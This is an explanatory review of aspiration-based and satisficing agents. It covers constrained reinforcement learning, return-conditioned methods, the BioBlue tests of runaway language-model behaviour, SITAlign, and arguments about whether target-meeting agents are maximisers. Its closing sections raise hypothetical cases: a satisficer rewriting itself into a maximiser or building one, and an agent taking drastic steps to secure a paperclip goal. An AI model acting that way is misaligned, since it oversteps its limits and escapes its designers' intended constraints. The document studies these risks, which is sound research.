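Miryoosefi and colleagues tested ApproPO on a small grid that represents a Mars rover's surroundings. The rover starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one without hitting a rock, and 5 per cent of its moves are in a random direction. The target limited the discounted probability of hitting a rock to at most 0.2 and required a reward of at least −0.17, which meant reaching the goal reasonably quickly. For comparison, they ran an established method for constrained Markov decision processes, which maximises the reward under the same safety limit.

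Over 25 runs, ApproPO met the safety limit on average and earned a similar reward to the other method, using a similar number of samples (about 8,000). The researchers had set the minimum reward slightly below what the other method achieved, so they knew the target was feasible. A user with a new task would not have this information.

A second test also required the rover to spread its visits almost evenly over part of the grid. The other method can't handle this because it accepts only a separate limit on each quantity. ApproPO met the requirement, even though this increased the dimension of $\lambda$ from 2 to 66. The algorithm only needs a way to find the nearest point in the target set. Unlike the simplex method, it never lists the set's corners, so it can also handle round sets.

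Other researchers also solve a complicated problem through a series of ordinary reward problems. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* uses recorded data to run a similar game, which ends when neither player could gain much by changing its choice. *Active Exploration via Experiment Design in Markov Chains* plans informative experiments this way, using the slope of the overall objective as the reward in each round.

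### Asking for a return

A more direct method is to tell the agent which return to reach. The Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this with a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. As *ACT* (2023) describes it, the network trains on recorded runs of a task, learning to predict each action from what has happened so far and the sum of the rewards still to come in that run. A user then enters a desired return, and the agent takes the actions the network predicts. After each step, the agent subtracts that step's reward from the target.

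No part of this procedure searches for the highest reward, so a user could ask for a moderate return. But the method breaks down when results depend on luck, as Paster, McIlraith and Ba show in *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022). In their example, an agent can take a certain reward of 1 or play one of two lotteries, and the recordings contain each option equally often. One lottery pays 1 half the time, but its losses are so large that it averages −2.5. Among the recorded runs that ended with a reward of 1, two thirds took the certain reward and one third won it in this lottery. An agent that asks for a reward of 1 copies these proportions and gets

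$$\tfrac23\cdot 1+\tfrac13\cdot(-2.5)\approx-0.17$$

on average. More data doesn't help, because the network learns the proportions correctly. They are misleading because the selected runs leave out everyone who played the lottery and lost.

The same happens with the shopping trip. Suppose a person walked and bought one pack on half of the recorded trips, and took the bus to buy one pack on the other half. The bus reaches the market two times in three, so among the trips that brought home three apples, 60 per cent were on foot and 40 per cent by bus. A robot asked for 3 apples will copy these proportions and average 0.6 · 3 + 0.4 · 2 = 2.6. A robot asked for 2.5 apples is worse off, because no recorded trip brought home 2.5 apples for it to copy. The Decision Transformer learns from the returns of single runs. Dima and colleagues' description of its goal, to make the expected return equal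 a chosen value, is therefore accurate only when chance plays little part.

Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, an agent that copies in this way can reliably reach a goal if and only if learning that a run reached the goal reveals nothing about how chance events turned out beyond what the run's actions already reveal. Returns usually don't meet this condition. The problem is easy to overlook because most standard test tasks for this kind of learning involve little or no chance.

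### Repairing the request

Their remedy, called ESPER, uses an average return as the target instead. It first sorts the recorded runs into groups. One network assigns the groups, and another learns to predict the next state from them. The first network learns to assign groups that don't help with this prediction but do indicate which actions the agent took. As a result, runs with the same behaviour should end up together, whether or not they were lucky. ESPER then averages the return in each group and trains the agent to predict actions from that average. In the shopping example, all the bus trips would form a group with an average of 2 apples, and a robot given a target of 3 would walk.

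Paster and colleagues tested the method on the lotteries, the board game Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, and the number puzzle 2048. They compared it with conservative Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action and prefers the best. The highest possible score in each task is 1.

| Task | Asking for a return | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
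|---|---|---|---|
| Lotteries | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

These are the best scores each method reached, averaged over three training runs. For an agent that should meet a target, it matters more that ESPER's returns were much closer to its target returns in all three tasks. But ESPER can only imitate averages that some group in the recordings has. If nobody in the household ever behaved in a way that averages 2.5 apples, meeting that target would require an added rule for mixing the groups.

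Some later repairs drop the target. *ACT* replaces the desired return with an action's advantage, which measures how much better the action is than the usual choice in that situation. This removes much of the effect of luck, but *ACT* is designed to get a higher return, and an advantage doesn't specify how many apples the agent should bring home.

### Dumas's experiments

Clément Dumas tried to build the target into the learning algorithm itself. He started from Q-learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return it can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, ordinary Q-learning moves this estimate towards the reward it received plus the highest estimate in the next state. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* replaces that highest estimate with a value between the lowest and the highest:

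$$\min_a Q(s',a)+\lambda\Bigl(\max_a Q(s',a)-\min_a Q(s',a)\Bigr).$$

The agent maximises when $\lambda=1$ and minimises when $\lambda=0$. Another intern proved that the estimates converge for every $\lambda$ in between.

However, the return depends on $\lambda$ differently in different tasks. In one of Dumas's examples, the agent first reaches a good state with probability $\lambda$ and then collects $20\lambda$ there on average. Its expected return is therefore $20\lambda^2$, so a $\lambda$ of one half gives 5 instead of 10. In his tests, the return rose linearly with $\lambda$ when the agent repeatedly chose between slot machines, but followed a curve in a boat race. A user would have to find the right $\lambda$ for each task by experiment.

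Dumas then let the user set the return directly. In theory, rescaling the target after each step is better than subtracting the rewards received so far from it, but subtraction worked better in the experiments. Early in training, the agent underestimated how much reward even its best actions would bring, so it chose those actions to reach the target. It kept choosing them as it explored less and less. An agent that subtracts can recover from this mistake if it stops collecting rewards once it has enough, while one that rescales depends entirely on its estimates.

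Dumas's last design separates the two tasks. The agent first learns a cautious lower policy and a moderately ambitious upper one, then keeps its target between their estimated values. The user can change the target without retraining, and the designer can add safety criteria to the choice of action. After 100,000 steps, both policies had settled in the boat race and the slot-machine task, but their estimates were still too low. After a million steps, rescaling had caught up with subtraction. The design still did poorly on an empty grid. Dumas suspects that the lower policy mostly stayed in a corner while the upper one headed for the exit, so neither learned much about the squares in between, but he did not have time to test this.

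The team attributed these failures to learning and turned to planning. The last design remains part of the planning algorithm, which uses its two policies as the reference policies for a single metric. Dima and colleagues report preliminary experiments with one metric, which suggest that an agent can learn such policies and their values well enough. They also note that the agent would have to learn the probability of each next state to use criteria such as disordering potential, and that criteria that depend on its own later behaviour would require another learning pass.

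### Targets for more than an average

All these methods aim for an average or for a single return. In active inference, a theory that began in neuroscience, the target is a whole probability distribution over what the agent will observe. For example, a household could ask for three apples on 90 per cent of days and six on the other 10 per cent, which averages 3.3 apples. A plan that alternates between six apples and none in the right proportions has the same average but doesn't match the request. However, the user has to specify much more, and few people know what distribution they want for everything a robot might see. Dima and colleagues think active inference allows too wide a range of goals to study many questions about aspirations formally, and they place their own approach between it and a single target return.

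*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives a different way to control single runs. The agent maximises the average of a score that depends on all the Totals of a run. In the paper's example, a taxi has time for three rides in district A, two in district B, or one in each. No weighted sum of the two ride counts is highest for one ride in each district, but their product is.

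The agent has to keep track of what it has already collected, like the cook who needs both fish and wood. Peng and colleagues round the collected amounts to a grid to limit the number of combinations the agent has to consider. They prove that the agent comes close to the best possible score if small changes in the Totals never change the score much. The number of combinations still grows quickly with the number of metrics. If each Total can reach 100 and the grid has a spacing of 1, there are about 10,000 combinations for two metrics and about a trillion for six. A designer could use this method for targets by choosing a score that is highest inside the acceptable range and falls gradually outside it. The agent would then aim for the range on every run, but it would still be maximising a score.

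The word "aspiration" also appears in research on games with many learners. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (Chasparis, 2025) studies whether players who learn independently settle into a stable pattern, which is a different problem from keeping one agent's results within a range.

Learning to meet convex targets therefore has solid guarantees, but these guarantees rely on reward maximisers as components, and the experiments described here are small. Among the recent methods, the one by Peng and colleagues and the fairness method by Chouaki and colleagues still maximise a score, while Gan and Mandal's method needs a known model. Dumas's agents come closest to learning to meet a moderate target without an internal maximiser, but they also missed it most often.

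## Language models given several targets

Dumas had to redesign his agents' learning algorithm to give them a target, but the user of a language model can write the target into the instructions. A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word. It can act as an agent if a program repeatedly describes the situation to it, carries out the action it names and reports the result. Nobody writes the rule by which the model chooses its actions, so researchers have to run experiments to find out whether it keeps to a target.

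### Potatoes and set points

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) ran such experiments with four simple tasks. Two of the tasks involve homeostasis, the process by which living things keep quantities such as body temperature near a set point.

| Task | Choice at each step | What earns the best rewards |
|---|---|---|
| One set point | How many potatoes to eat | Keeping one internal level near its target |
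| Two set points | How much to eat of two resources | Keeping two independent levels near their targets |
| Balancing | How to divide up to 10 units between two harvests | Keeping the two totals similar, because each further unit of a harvest earns less |
| Sustainability | How many potatoes to harvest | A steady harvest that leaves enough to regrow |

In the homeostasis tasks, the levels rise and fall at random. Eating can only raise a level, so if a level is too high, the model has to wait for it to fall. The model sees the current values at each step and receives rewards as text after each action. It also sees the history of the run, although the current values are enough to choose well.

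The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024. Each did ten runs of every task, with 100 steps per run. The balancing task also had a second version of the instructions, with a hint that balance is beneficial.

All the instructions tell the model to "optimise for the best rewards", so a maximiser that understood the rewards would do well at all four tasks. The experiments test whether a language model can remember over many steps that there can be too much of something, which is more basic than whether it can stop maximising.

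### How the runs went wrong

With one set point, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku both mostly succeeded. In the sustainability task, GPT-4o mini let the potatoes grow to the maximum and then harvested too few, often in a repeating cycle of 2, 3 and 4. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too many, but never used up the stock.

With two set points, both models sometimes pushed one level far beyond its target. The most extreme example is a run by GPT-4o mini. These are some of its steps, with both levels measured from their targets before the model acts:

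| Step | Level A | Level B | Eats of A | Eats of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | +5 | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | +4 | +3 | 0 | 5 |
| 9 | −2 | +5 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | +1 | +10 | 0 | 10 |
| 31 | +4 | +301 | 0 | 15 |
| 99 | 0 | +10,657 | 0 | 325 |
| 100 | −6 | +10,984 | 6 | 0 |

At step 7 both levels were too high, and the model correctly ate nothing. In all the later steps that Pihlakas and Kuriakose print, the model ate roughly the missing amount of A and no B when A was below its target. Otherwise it ate some B, although B was already too high. From step 31, each portion of B was five units larger than the last.

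In this run, A stayed within about ten units of its target, which doesn't fit Pihlakas and Kuriakose's description of the models as neglecting one objective while maximising the other. Their suggestion that the models have trouble doing nothing when there are two quantities to manage fits better.

In one run of the balancing task without the hint, Claude 3.5 Haiku began by dividing its harvest fairly evenly between the two objectives. It then moved towards the first, mostly one unit at a time, and from step 11 to the end it harvested 10 units of the first and none of the second. Its final totals were 1,076 and 154. If the rewards were logarithmic, like the household's utility in the shopping model, another unit of the second objective would by then have added seven times as much reward as another unit of the first. The hint improved the results considerably, but in one run with it, GPT-4o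 mini still went from an even split to harvesting none of the first objective and 10 units of the second within six steps, and never changed back.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose report no failure rates, but the labels on their examples allow a rough estimate. Their annotated files contain only the runs with failures. One example comes from the ninth sheet for GPT-4o mini on two set points, so if each sheet holds one run, at least nine of the ten runs went wrong in some way. Another comes from the sixth sheet for Claude 3.5 Haiku on balancing without the hint, which suggests at least six of ten. Some of these failures may be mild, since the annotations also cover needless repetition.

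The failures started anywhere from the first few steps to step 67, and Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that the models usually did not recover. They warn against averaging the runs, because runs that favour A cancel out runs that favour B. An aspiration for the expected Total has the same problem.

### Possible causes

The models did not run out of memory, because 100 short steps contain far less text than they can take in at once. Pihlakas and colleagues point to a similar result from Vending-Bench, a test in which language models run a simulated vending-machine business. Every model broke down in some runs, with no clear link to when its memory filled up.

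A later version of *BioBlue* proposes that the models increasingly continue the pattern of their own recent actions instead of following the instructions. This is plausible for a system that has learned to continue text, since the natural continuation of 15, 20, 25 is 30. It is also supported by another run, in which GPT-4o mini ate 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and then 3 units of B in successive steps while B was more than 200 units above its target. An agent maximising B would not eat less at each step, and one trying to return to the target would eat none.

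Other researchers have seen similar behaviour. *UltraHorizon* (2025), a test of language models on very long exploration tasks, names "in-context locking", in which agents get stuck on their early habits and assumptions, as one of two root causes of failure. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, study how open-ended conversations between models settle into stable patterns that don't depend on the topic. But repetition alone can't explain the results, because the models did well on the task with one set point, which also produces a long history of numbers. The later version of *BioBlue* leaves the cause open.

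Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suspect that the models revert to behaviour learned in reinforcement learning, where more reward is always better. If so, the models treated the quantity as if it were the reward. In *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, Pihlakas (2025) notes that the models carried on after their rewards became negative, so they were not maximising their reward. The countdown suggests that they weren't maximising the amount they ate either.

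Another hypothesis is that the runaway behaviour arises because developers add up separate scores, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, when they train the models. A weighted sum of two amounts is usually highest when everything goes to one of them, as with the apples and euros. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest training with rewards that level off or fall as an amount grows. However, the rewards in the homeostasis tasks already have this shape, and their sum is highest when both levels are on target. Adding up scores could therefore cause the runaway behaviour only if the model also ignored these rewards and counted raw amounts.

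Pihlakas has proposed experiments to separate the explanations. One is to hide the history and give the model only the current values. If repetition is the cause, the failures should mostly disappear, although an extreme current value might still prompt the model to continue. Another is to insert runaway steps into the history of a successful run and check whether the model continues them. He also suggests asking the model what its main objective is after its behaviour changes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, distinguishes a model that makes more mistakes from one whose objective has shifted. The model's answer could help tell these apart, which the actions alone don't do in *BioBlue*.

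Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better. *ASIWorld* (2026) tests agents in a survival game, including one based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, though often only after many attempts. Visible progress counters seemed to keep them focused. The *BioBlue* tasks display the relevant numbers at every step, so they should suit such agents. But *ASIWorld* contains no quantities to keep at a set point, so its results don't show that the problem has gone away.

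### Thresholds during text generation

A designer can enforce limits from outside while the model writes, instead of relying on instructions. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents one such method, SITAlign. It treats writing as a Markov decision process in which the state is the text so far and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). Separate networks called reward models score the finished text on qualities such as helpfulness or harmlessness.

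Let $Q_i(s,z)$ be the score on reward $i$ that the finished text should get if the model adds token $z$ to text $s$. For each token, SITAlign looks for a policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{z\sim\pi}[Q_1(s,z)]-\beta_1\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\quad\text{such that}\quad\mathbb E_{z\sim\pi}[Q_i(s,z)]\ge\beta_i\ \text{ for } i\ge 2.$$

The first reward should be as high as possible, and each of the others must reach its threshold $\beta_i$ on average. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model $\pi_0$, and $\beta_1$ determines how strongly the method penalises it. The solution is

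$$\pi(z\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_0(z\mid s)\,\exp\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{\beta_1}\Bigl[Q_1(s,z)+\sum_{i\ge2}\lambda_iQ_i(s,z)\Bigr]\Bigr).$$

The multiplier $\lambda_i$ is zero if the text would meet threshold $i$ without it, and otherwise just large enough for the text to meet the threshold. The method still uses a weighted sum of rewards, but the user sets the thresholds and the algorithm recalculates the weights for each token.

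Suppose the original model finds two next words equally likely. The first leads to a helpfulness of 1 and a harmlessness of −16, and the second to 0 and −8. With $\beta_1=1$ and no threshold, the first word has a probability of 73 per cent, and the average harmlessness is about −13.8. If the threshold is −12, the multiplier has to be 1/8, which makes the two words equally likely again and brings the average harmlessness to exactly −12. The less harmless word still appears half the time because the threshold, like an aspiration, applies to an average.

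Solving this problem exactly for every token would take too long. SITAlign considers only ten candidate tokens at a time, estimates the scores by sampling complete continuations from other trained models, and calculates the multipliers from an approximate formula. The paper proves bounds on how far the result can be from the ideal one, but these bounds apply to a combination of the main reward and the constraints, so they don't guarantee that the text meets each threshold.

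To show that a threshold can be enough, the researchers sorted answers from a small model, Zephyr-7B-β, by their harmlessness score, which ranged from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90 per cent of the answers scoring −12 or more to be harmless. The threshold applies to a learned score, which can be wrong about harm, as the remaining answers illustrate.

The main experiments used three combinations of rewards:

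| Dataset | Original model | Reward to maximise | Reward with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Zephyr-7B-β | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
| Anthropic-HH | MPT-7B-Chat | Helpfulness | Humour |
| Summarize-from-Feedback | Minotaur-7B | Summary quality | Faithfulness |

GPT-4 compared each method's answers with those of the original model, and the win-tie rate is the share it judged to be at least as good. The researchers set the thresholds so that SITAlign would reach a win-tie rate of 50 per cent on the second reward. On the first reward, SITAlign beat MOD, an earlier method that maximises a fixed weighted combination of the rewards, in all three experiments. The margin in helpfulness was 22.3 per cent on PKU-SafeRLHF and about 10 per cent on Anthropic-HH.

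However, MOD scored higher on the second reward, so some of SITAlign's advantage in helpfulness may come from requiring less harmlessness or humour. A fairer test would adjust MOD's weights until it also scored 50 per cent on the second reward, and then compare helpfulness. When the researchers raised SITAlign's threshold, helpfulness fell and the second reward rose at first, then levelled off at high thresholds. The researchers conclude that there is little point in maximising the second reward, but it may also have levelled off because the approximate multipliers could not raise it further.

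SITAlign only partly avoids maximising. It maximises the main reward as far as the thresholds and the divergence penalty allow, much like an agent in a constrained Markov decision process. If becoming more helpful means becoming less harmless, it makes that trade until harmlessness falls to its threshold. The paper presents this as satisficing, although Simon's simplest satisficing rule doesn't involve maximising anything.

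SITAlign would be much closer to an aspiration if the designer dropped the main reward and set both a lower and an upper limit for every score. It would then look for the policy that meets all the limits while staying as close as possible to the original model. The formula would barely change, except that scores that are too high would get negative multipliers. The SatisfIA team's ban on maximising would probably allow this, because it covers functions of what happens in the world, not properties of the policy itself. The paper doesn't test this version or show whether thresholds reduce the harm from pursuing a flawed reward too far, which is the main reason to want them here.

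### Learned rules and written ones

Neither model in *BioBlue* has the handwritten decision algorithm that the SatisfIA team requires, so the models' failures aren't evidence against the aspiration algorithms. A program for the two set points needs only one rule, which is to eat the missing amount if a level is below its target and otherwise eat nothing. This would keep both levels about as close to their targets as the random changes allow, however many steps it ran.

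The experiments give limited support to the team's reason for the requirement. Both models could follow the right rule for a while, so they would have passed a short test, but their rule was not fixed like a handwritten one, and their behaviour later changed. The evidence comes from only two small models, and a better-trained model might keep to the rule much longer.

A written rule, such as the rescaling step in the aspiration algorithms, also controls how a target changes. In a slot-machine experiment that Pihlakas and colleagues cite, language models went bankrupt much more often when they could choose their own target amounts and bets. The experiment gave the models both choices together, so choosing their own targets may not have caused the increase in bankruptcies.

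None of these tests can show whether a handwritten rule would work in a complicated environment. The rule for the potatoes is easy because the program receives the exact levels. A household robot would need a world model, which in practice it would have to learn. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, tested language models on tasks where the researchers knew the true state at every step. As the tasks became harder, performance held up and then suddenly collapsed, and the agents lost track of the true state before their actions went wrong. If a handwritten rule relied on a world model that failed in this way, it would calculate the action for a situation the robot was not in.

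SITAlign already combines the two approaches, since people wrote the formula that chooses each token and trained networks supply the scores. But its experiments involve single answers, not tasks with a hundred dependent steps. A more direct test would repeat the *BioBlue* tasks with a language model that only predicts the result of each action and an aspiration algorithm that makes the choices. If the levels still went out of control, the cause would be the model's predictions.

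## Can a target-meeting agent be described as a maximiser?

Programmers can check that an agent with a handwritten decision rule never searches for a maximum, but some critics think this makes no difference. When Heitzig published his research agenda for non-optimising agents, one reader objected that the idea of an agent that optimises nothing is incoherent. The reader argued that if an agent never makes a circular series of trades that leaves it with a loss, a utility function can describe its goal. "Non-maximising" would then be an empty label, and we should ask which function the agent maximises.

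Heitzig answers that a maximiser starts with a function and searches for its maximum, whereas an observer can only fit a function to the behaviour of Heitzig's agent afterwards. The reader also asked about a paperclip maximiser that pauses for one second in every hundred. Under Heitzig's definition it is still a maximiser, because whenever it is running, it searches for the plan with the most paperclips.

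### The theorem behind the objection

The objection also rests on a theorem that is much less trivial. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern studied preferences between lotteries, which give each possible outcome a probability. They set four conditions:

- The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (transitivity).
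- If it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity).
- Its preference between A and B stays the same if it gets each of them only with probability $p$, and otherwise gets the same lottery C (independence).

An agent whose preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms behaves as if it assigned a utility $u(x)$ to each outcome $x$ and always chose the lottery with the highest average utility, $\sum_x p(x)u(x)$.

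The usual argument for such conditions is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to an orange, an orange to a pear, and a pear to an apple, and will pay a cent for each improvement. After three trades it has its original fruit back and is three cents poorer, and a trader can repeat this until the agent's money runs out. This argument supports transitivity, but an agent can have transitive preferences and still violate independence.

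### A coin toss that is better than either prize

Suppose a robot should bring home 5 apples on average, and it can choose between 0 apples for certain, 10 apples for certain, and a fair coin toss between the two. Only the coin toss meets the target.

No utility function over numbers of apples can reproduce this ranking. The expected utility of the toss is $\tfrac12u(0)+\tfrac12u(10)$, the average of the two certain options' utilities, so it can't be higher than both. The robot also violates independence. It finds zero and ten apples equally unacceptable, so replacing a half chance of ten with a half chance of zero should make no difference. But it turns the acceptable toss into a certain zero, which is unacceptable.

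The robot's ranking still fits a formula, as long as the formula can use the whole probability distribution. If $X$ is the number of apples, the robot acts as if it were minimising $(\mathbb E[X]-5)^2$. This is different from minimising the average squared miss, which an expected-utility maximiser could do:

$$\mathbb E\bigl[(X-5)^2\bigr]=(\mathbb E[X]-5)^2+\mathrm{Var}(X).$$

| Option | Squared miss of the average | Average squared miss |
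|---|---|---|
| No apples | 25 | 25 |
| Ten apples | 25 | 25 |
| Fair toss between them | 0 | 25 |
| Five apples | 0 | 0 |

The expected-utility maximiser aims for 5 apples every time and gains nothing from the toss, while the robot is indifferent between the toss and a certain 5 apples.

A defender of expected utility can include the toss in the description of the outcome, so that "ten apples won in a fair toss" has a higher utility than "ten apples". But with outcomes this detailed, expected utility can fit almost any behaviour, so the theorem rules out almost nothing.

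### Can a trader exploit the robot?

Violating independence can lead an agent to pay repeatedly for the same gamble. Suppose the robot tosses the coin and wins ten apples. If it now judged its situation afresh, its average would be 10 instead of 5, so it would pay a small fee to exchange the apples for a new toss. That toss would also leave it with zero or ten apples, so it would pay again.

Economists who defend choices of this kind reply that the agent can take past events into account when it chooses. Mark Machina gave the example of a mother with one treat and two children. She prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child outright. When the loser asks for another toss, she refuses, because she wanted a fair procedure and both children have already had their chance. Heitzig makes the related point that a trader can exploit an agent's inconsistent preferences only if the agent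 always acts on them automatically.

The aspiration algorithms work like the mother, because the agent remembers its aspiration and updates it after every step. If a win leaves ten apples as the only possible result, the robot's target becomes ten. An unexpected trader then has nothing to offer the robot, because keeping the apples meets the new target exactly.

The update also matters when nothing depends on chance. *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) gives an example, restated here with fruit. An agent first receives one apple, then chooses between 2 apples with 20 oranges and 3 apples with 1 orange. The target is 3.5 apples and 20 oranges. Missing it by 19 oranges is as bad as missing it by one apple, and only the worse of the two misses counts.

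At the start, the first choice leads to 3 apples and 20 oranges, a miss of 0.5, and the second leads to 4 apples and 1 orange, a miss of 1. The agent plans to make the first choice. But if it later compares only the fruit still to come with the original target, the first choice misses by 1.5 and the second by 1, so it switches to the second. Rodriguez-Soto calls such plans contradictory and proves that they can't occur if the utility is a weighted sum. An aspiration agent avoids the contradiction by subtracting the fruit it has already received from its target. After the first apple, its target is 2.5 apples and 20 oranges, and the first choice is still better.

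Updating the target doesn't protect the robot from every trader. Suppose it knows from the start that it can pay one euro to exchange its winnings once for a new toss. After a win it can average between 5 and 10 apples, and after a loss between 0 and 5, so before the toss it can average between 2.5 and 7.5. The target of 5 is the midpoint of that range, so Algorithm 1 aims for the midpoint after each outcome, which is 7.5 after a win and 2.5 after a loss. To get these averages, the robot pays for the exchange half the time, although it would also have met the target by never exchanging.

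The robot wastes this money because it has no target for money. If the household adds spending as a metric and caps its average at ten cents, the simplex algorithm guarantees that the average loss is at most ten cents, provided the world model includes the trader.

Critics of Machina's view can still ask why a prize the robot might have won, but didn't, should affect what it does now. This objection is weaker for a weekly errand than for a one-time task, because the losing weeks really happen.

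### What a reward can express

With several metrics, the objection becomes a question about rewards. Suppose the household asks for exactly 21 apples and 23 euros on average, a point $x$ inside the quadrilateral of what the robot can achieve. Take any list of weights $w$ for the two metrics, not both zero. Since $x$ is inside, the robot can also achieve a point a small distance away in the direction of $w$, and there the weighted sum is

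$$w\cdot(x+\varepsilon w)=w\cdot x+\varepsilon\,\lVert w\rVert^2>w\cdot x.$$

So $x$ is not a maximum for these weights, or for any others unless both are zero. For example, if an apple counts as 1 and a euro as −½, $x$ scores 9.5, but 22 apples for 22.5 euros would score 10.75. If both weights are zero, every policy is a maximum, so calling the agent a maximiser does not distinguish its policy from any other.

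This proof covers only weighted sums of the metrics. A designer could instead reward particular actions, for example with one point for walking and another for buying exactly one pack, and a maximiser would then follow that plan. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that some reward of this kind exists for every policy that doesn't randomise. But an aspiration agent often has to randomise to meet its target, and no reward can make tossing a coin between two actions the only best choice, because if the toss is optimal, each action is also optimal on its own.

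Skalse and Abate therefore use a stricter standard, under which a reward must rank all policies in the same order as the task does. They argue that the reward has to rank imperfect policies correctly too, because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment. They prove that if a task ranks policies by their expected results on several metrics, a single reward can reproduce the ranking only if a weighted sum of the metrics can. They compare this to the economist John Harsanyi's theorem that if a group's expected utility depends only on its members' expected utilities, it must be a weighted sum of them.

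An agent that aims for a target generally can't be described as maximising a weighted sum, because the sum always improves in one direction, while results get worse on both sides of a target. A one-sided threshold can't be described this way either. If the agent only needs to average at least 21 apples, then averages of 25 and 30 are equally good, but an agent maximising a reward for apples would prefer 30. The only exceptions are trivial cases in which every policy reaches the threshold or none does.

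However, the same negative result applies to agents that clearly maximise something. One raises the first metric to a threshold and then maximises the second, and another maximises whichever metric is lowest. So an agent can be a maximiser even if it has no matching reward. The stricter standard also matters less for a planning agent with a correct model, which can calculate an acceptable policy without ranking the unacceptable ones.

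*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers a task closer to an aspiration, in which the user divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It proves that sometimes no reward makes all the acceptable policies equally good and all the others worse. For example, no such reward exists for a robot on a grid that may go in any direction but must never turn.

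The earlier task of buying exactly one apple over two days has the same structure as another example in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022). The robot has two acceptable plans, buying only on the first day or only on the second, and two unacceptable ones, buying on both days or neither. Suppose the state records only the day, so the reward for each choice on a given day is always the same. The total reward of the two acceptable plans then equals that of the two unacceptable plans, because each pair contains every daily choice exactly once. So the acceptable plans can't both be better than the unacceptable ones. The paper calls this the entailment case, as opposed to examples that depend on what the agent would do in a state it never reaches.

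Adding the number of apples bought so far to the state solves the problem, because the designer can then reward the robot for finishing with exactly one apple. Whether a reward can express the task therefore depends on what the state records. Abel and colleagues consider only rewards that do not depend on the past, and only policies without randomness.

They also tested how common the problem is in small environments, most with four states and three actions. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies. In nearly all settings, some sets had no matching reward. Sets whose policies differed more were less likely to have one. Very different policies can meet the same aspiration, so probably many aspirations have no matching reward either, but the experiment did not test this.

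Rewards of this type are only one way to specify an objective. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 ways in pairs. If the formalism is general enough, a target-meeting agent can be described as a maximiser. Rodriguez-Soto proves that if preferences are complete and transitive and a best policy exists in every state, some utility function has exactly the same best policies. For an aspiration, this function can be 1 if the average lies in the target set and 0 otherwise. The proof also assigns a positive number to the best results and 0 to everything else, so we have to know which results are best before we can write the function down.

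The condition that a best policy exists can fail for a maximiser. In another of Rodriguez-Soto's examples, an agent gets one unit of the first good with probability $p$ and one unit of the second otherwise. Its utility is half the average amount of the first good, plus the average amount of the second, plus a bonus of 1 if $p$ is above zero. For any positive $p$ this equals $2-p/2$, so a smaller positive $p$ is always better, but at $p=0$ the agent loses the bonus and gets only 1. No policy is therefore best, though the agent could easily meet a target such as an average of 0.05 to 0.1 units of the first good.

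### Where the algorithm still maximises

An aspiration agent's program does some maximisation, first when it computes its reference policies and again when it solves the linear program that makes the free candidate as likely as possible.

The agent is not a maximiser by Heitzig's definition, because it normally uses the reference policies only to calculate what is possible. But if a user sets the target for a single metric at the top of the possible range, the agent follows the maximising policy exactly. An error elsewhere in the program could also make the agent follow this policy, since it is already in memory.

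An agent with a fixed target can also become a maximiser by maximising its probability of meeting that target. Another reader of Heitzig's agenda warned that an AI told to make a billion paperclips might take drastic steps to improve its odds. Heitzig replied that a permissible aspiration must set the desired probability of success sufficiently far below 100 per cent. A delivery robot that should be on time with a probability between 0.9 and 0.95 has no reason to pursue certainty. An instruction of "at least 0.9" would allow the robot to aim for a higher probability but not require it.

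The SatisfIA team's ban on maximising functions of the state or history of the world might allow an agent to maximise a property of its own policy, such as randomness, within limits. On that reading, the linear program is allowed because the probability of taking an action is a property of the policy. The reference policies are allowed only if the ban applies to what the agent aims for and not to every intermediate calculation.

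The boundary also needs a more precise definition. The square of the expected number of apples depends on the whole distribution and is not the average of any score for single histories. But the policy that maximises this square also maximises the expected number of apples, so an agent could satisfy the wording of the rule and still buy everything at the market.

### Getting a maximiser to do the work

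An agent that doesn't maximise anything itself may still cause another system to do so. Stuart Armstrong considers a satisficer that needs its expected utility to reach a threshold. A maximiser with the same utility function and abilities would do at least as well in its place. So if the satisficer has an adequate plan, turning itself into a maximiser, or building one, is normally adequate too, and its decision rule gives it no reason not to. If the satisficer can easily rewrite its own program, becoming a maximiser may even be the simplest plan.

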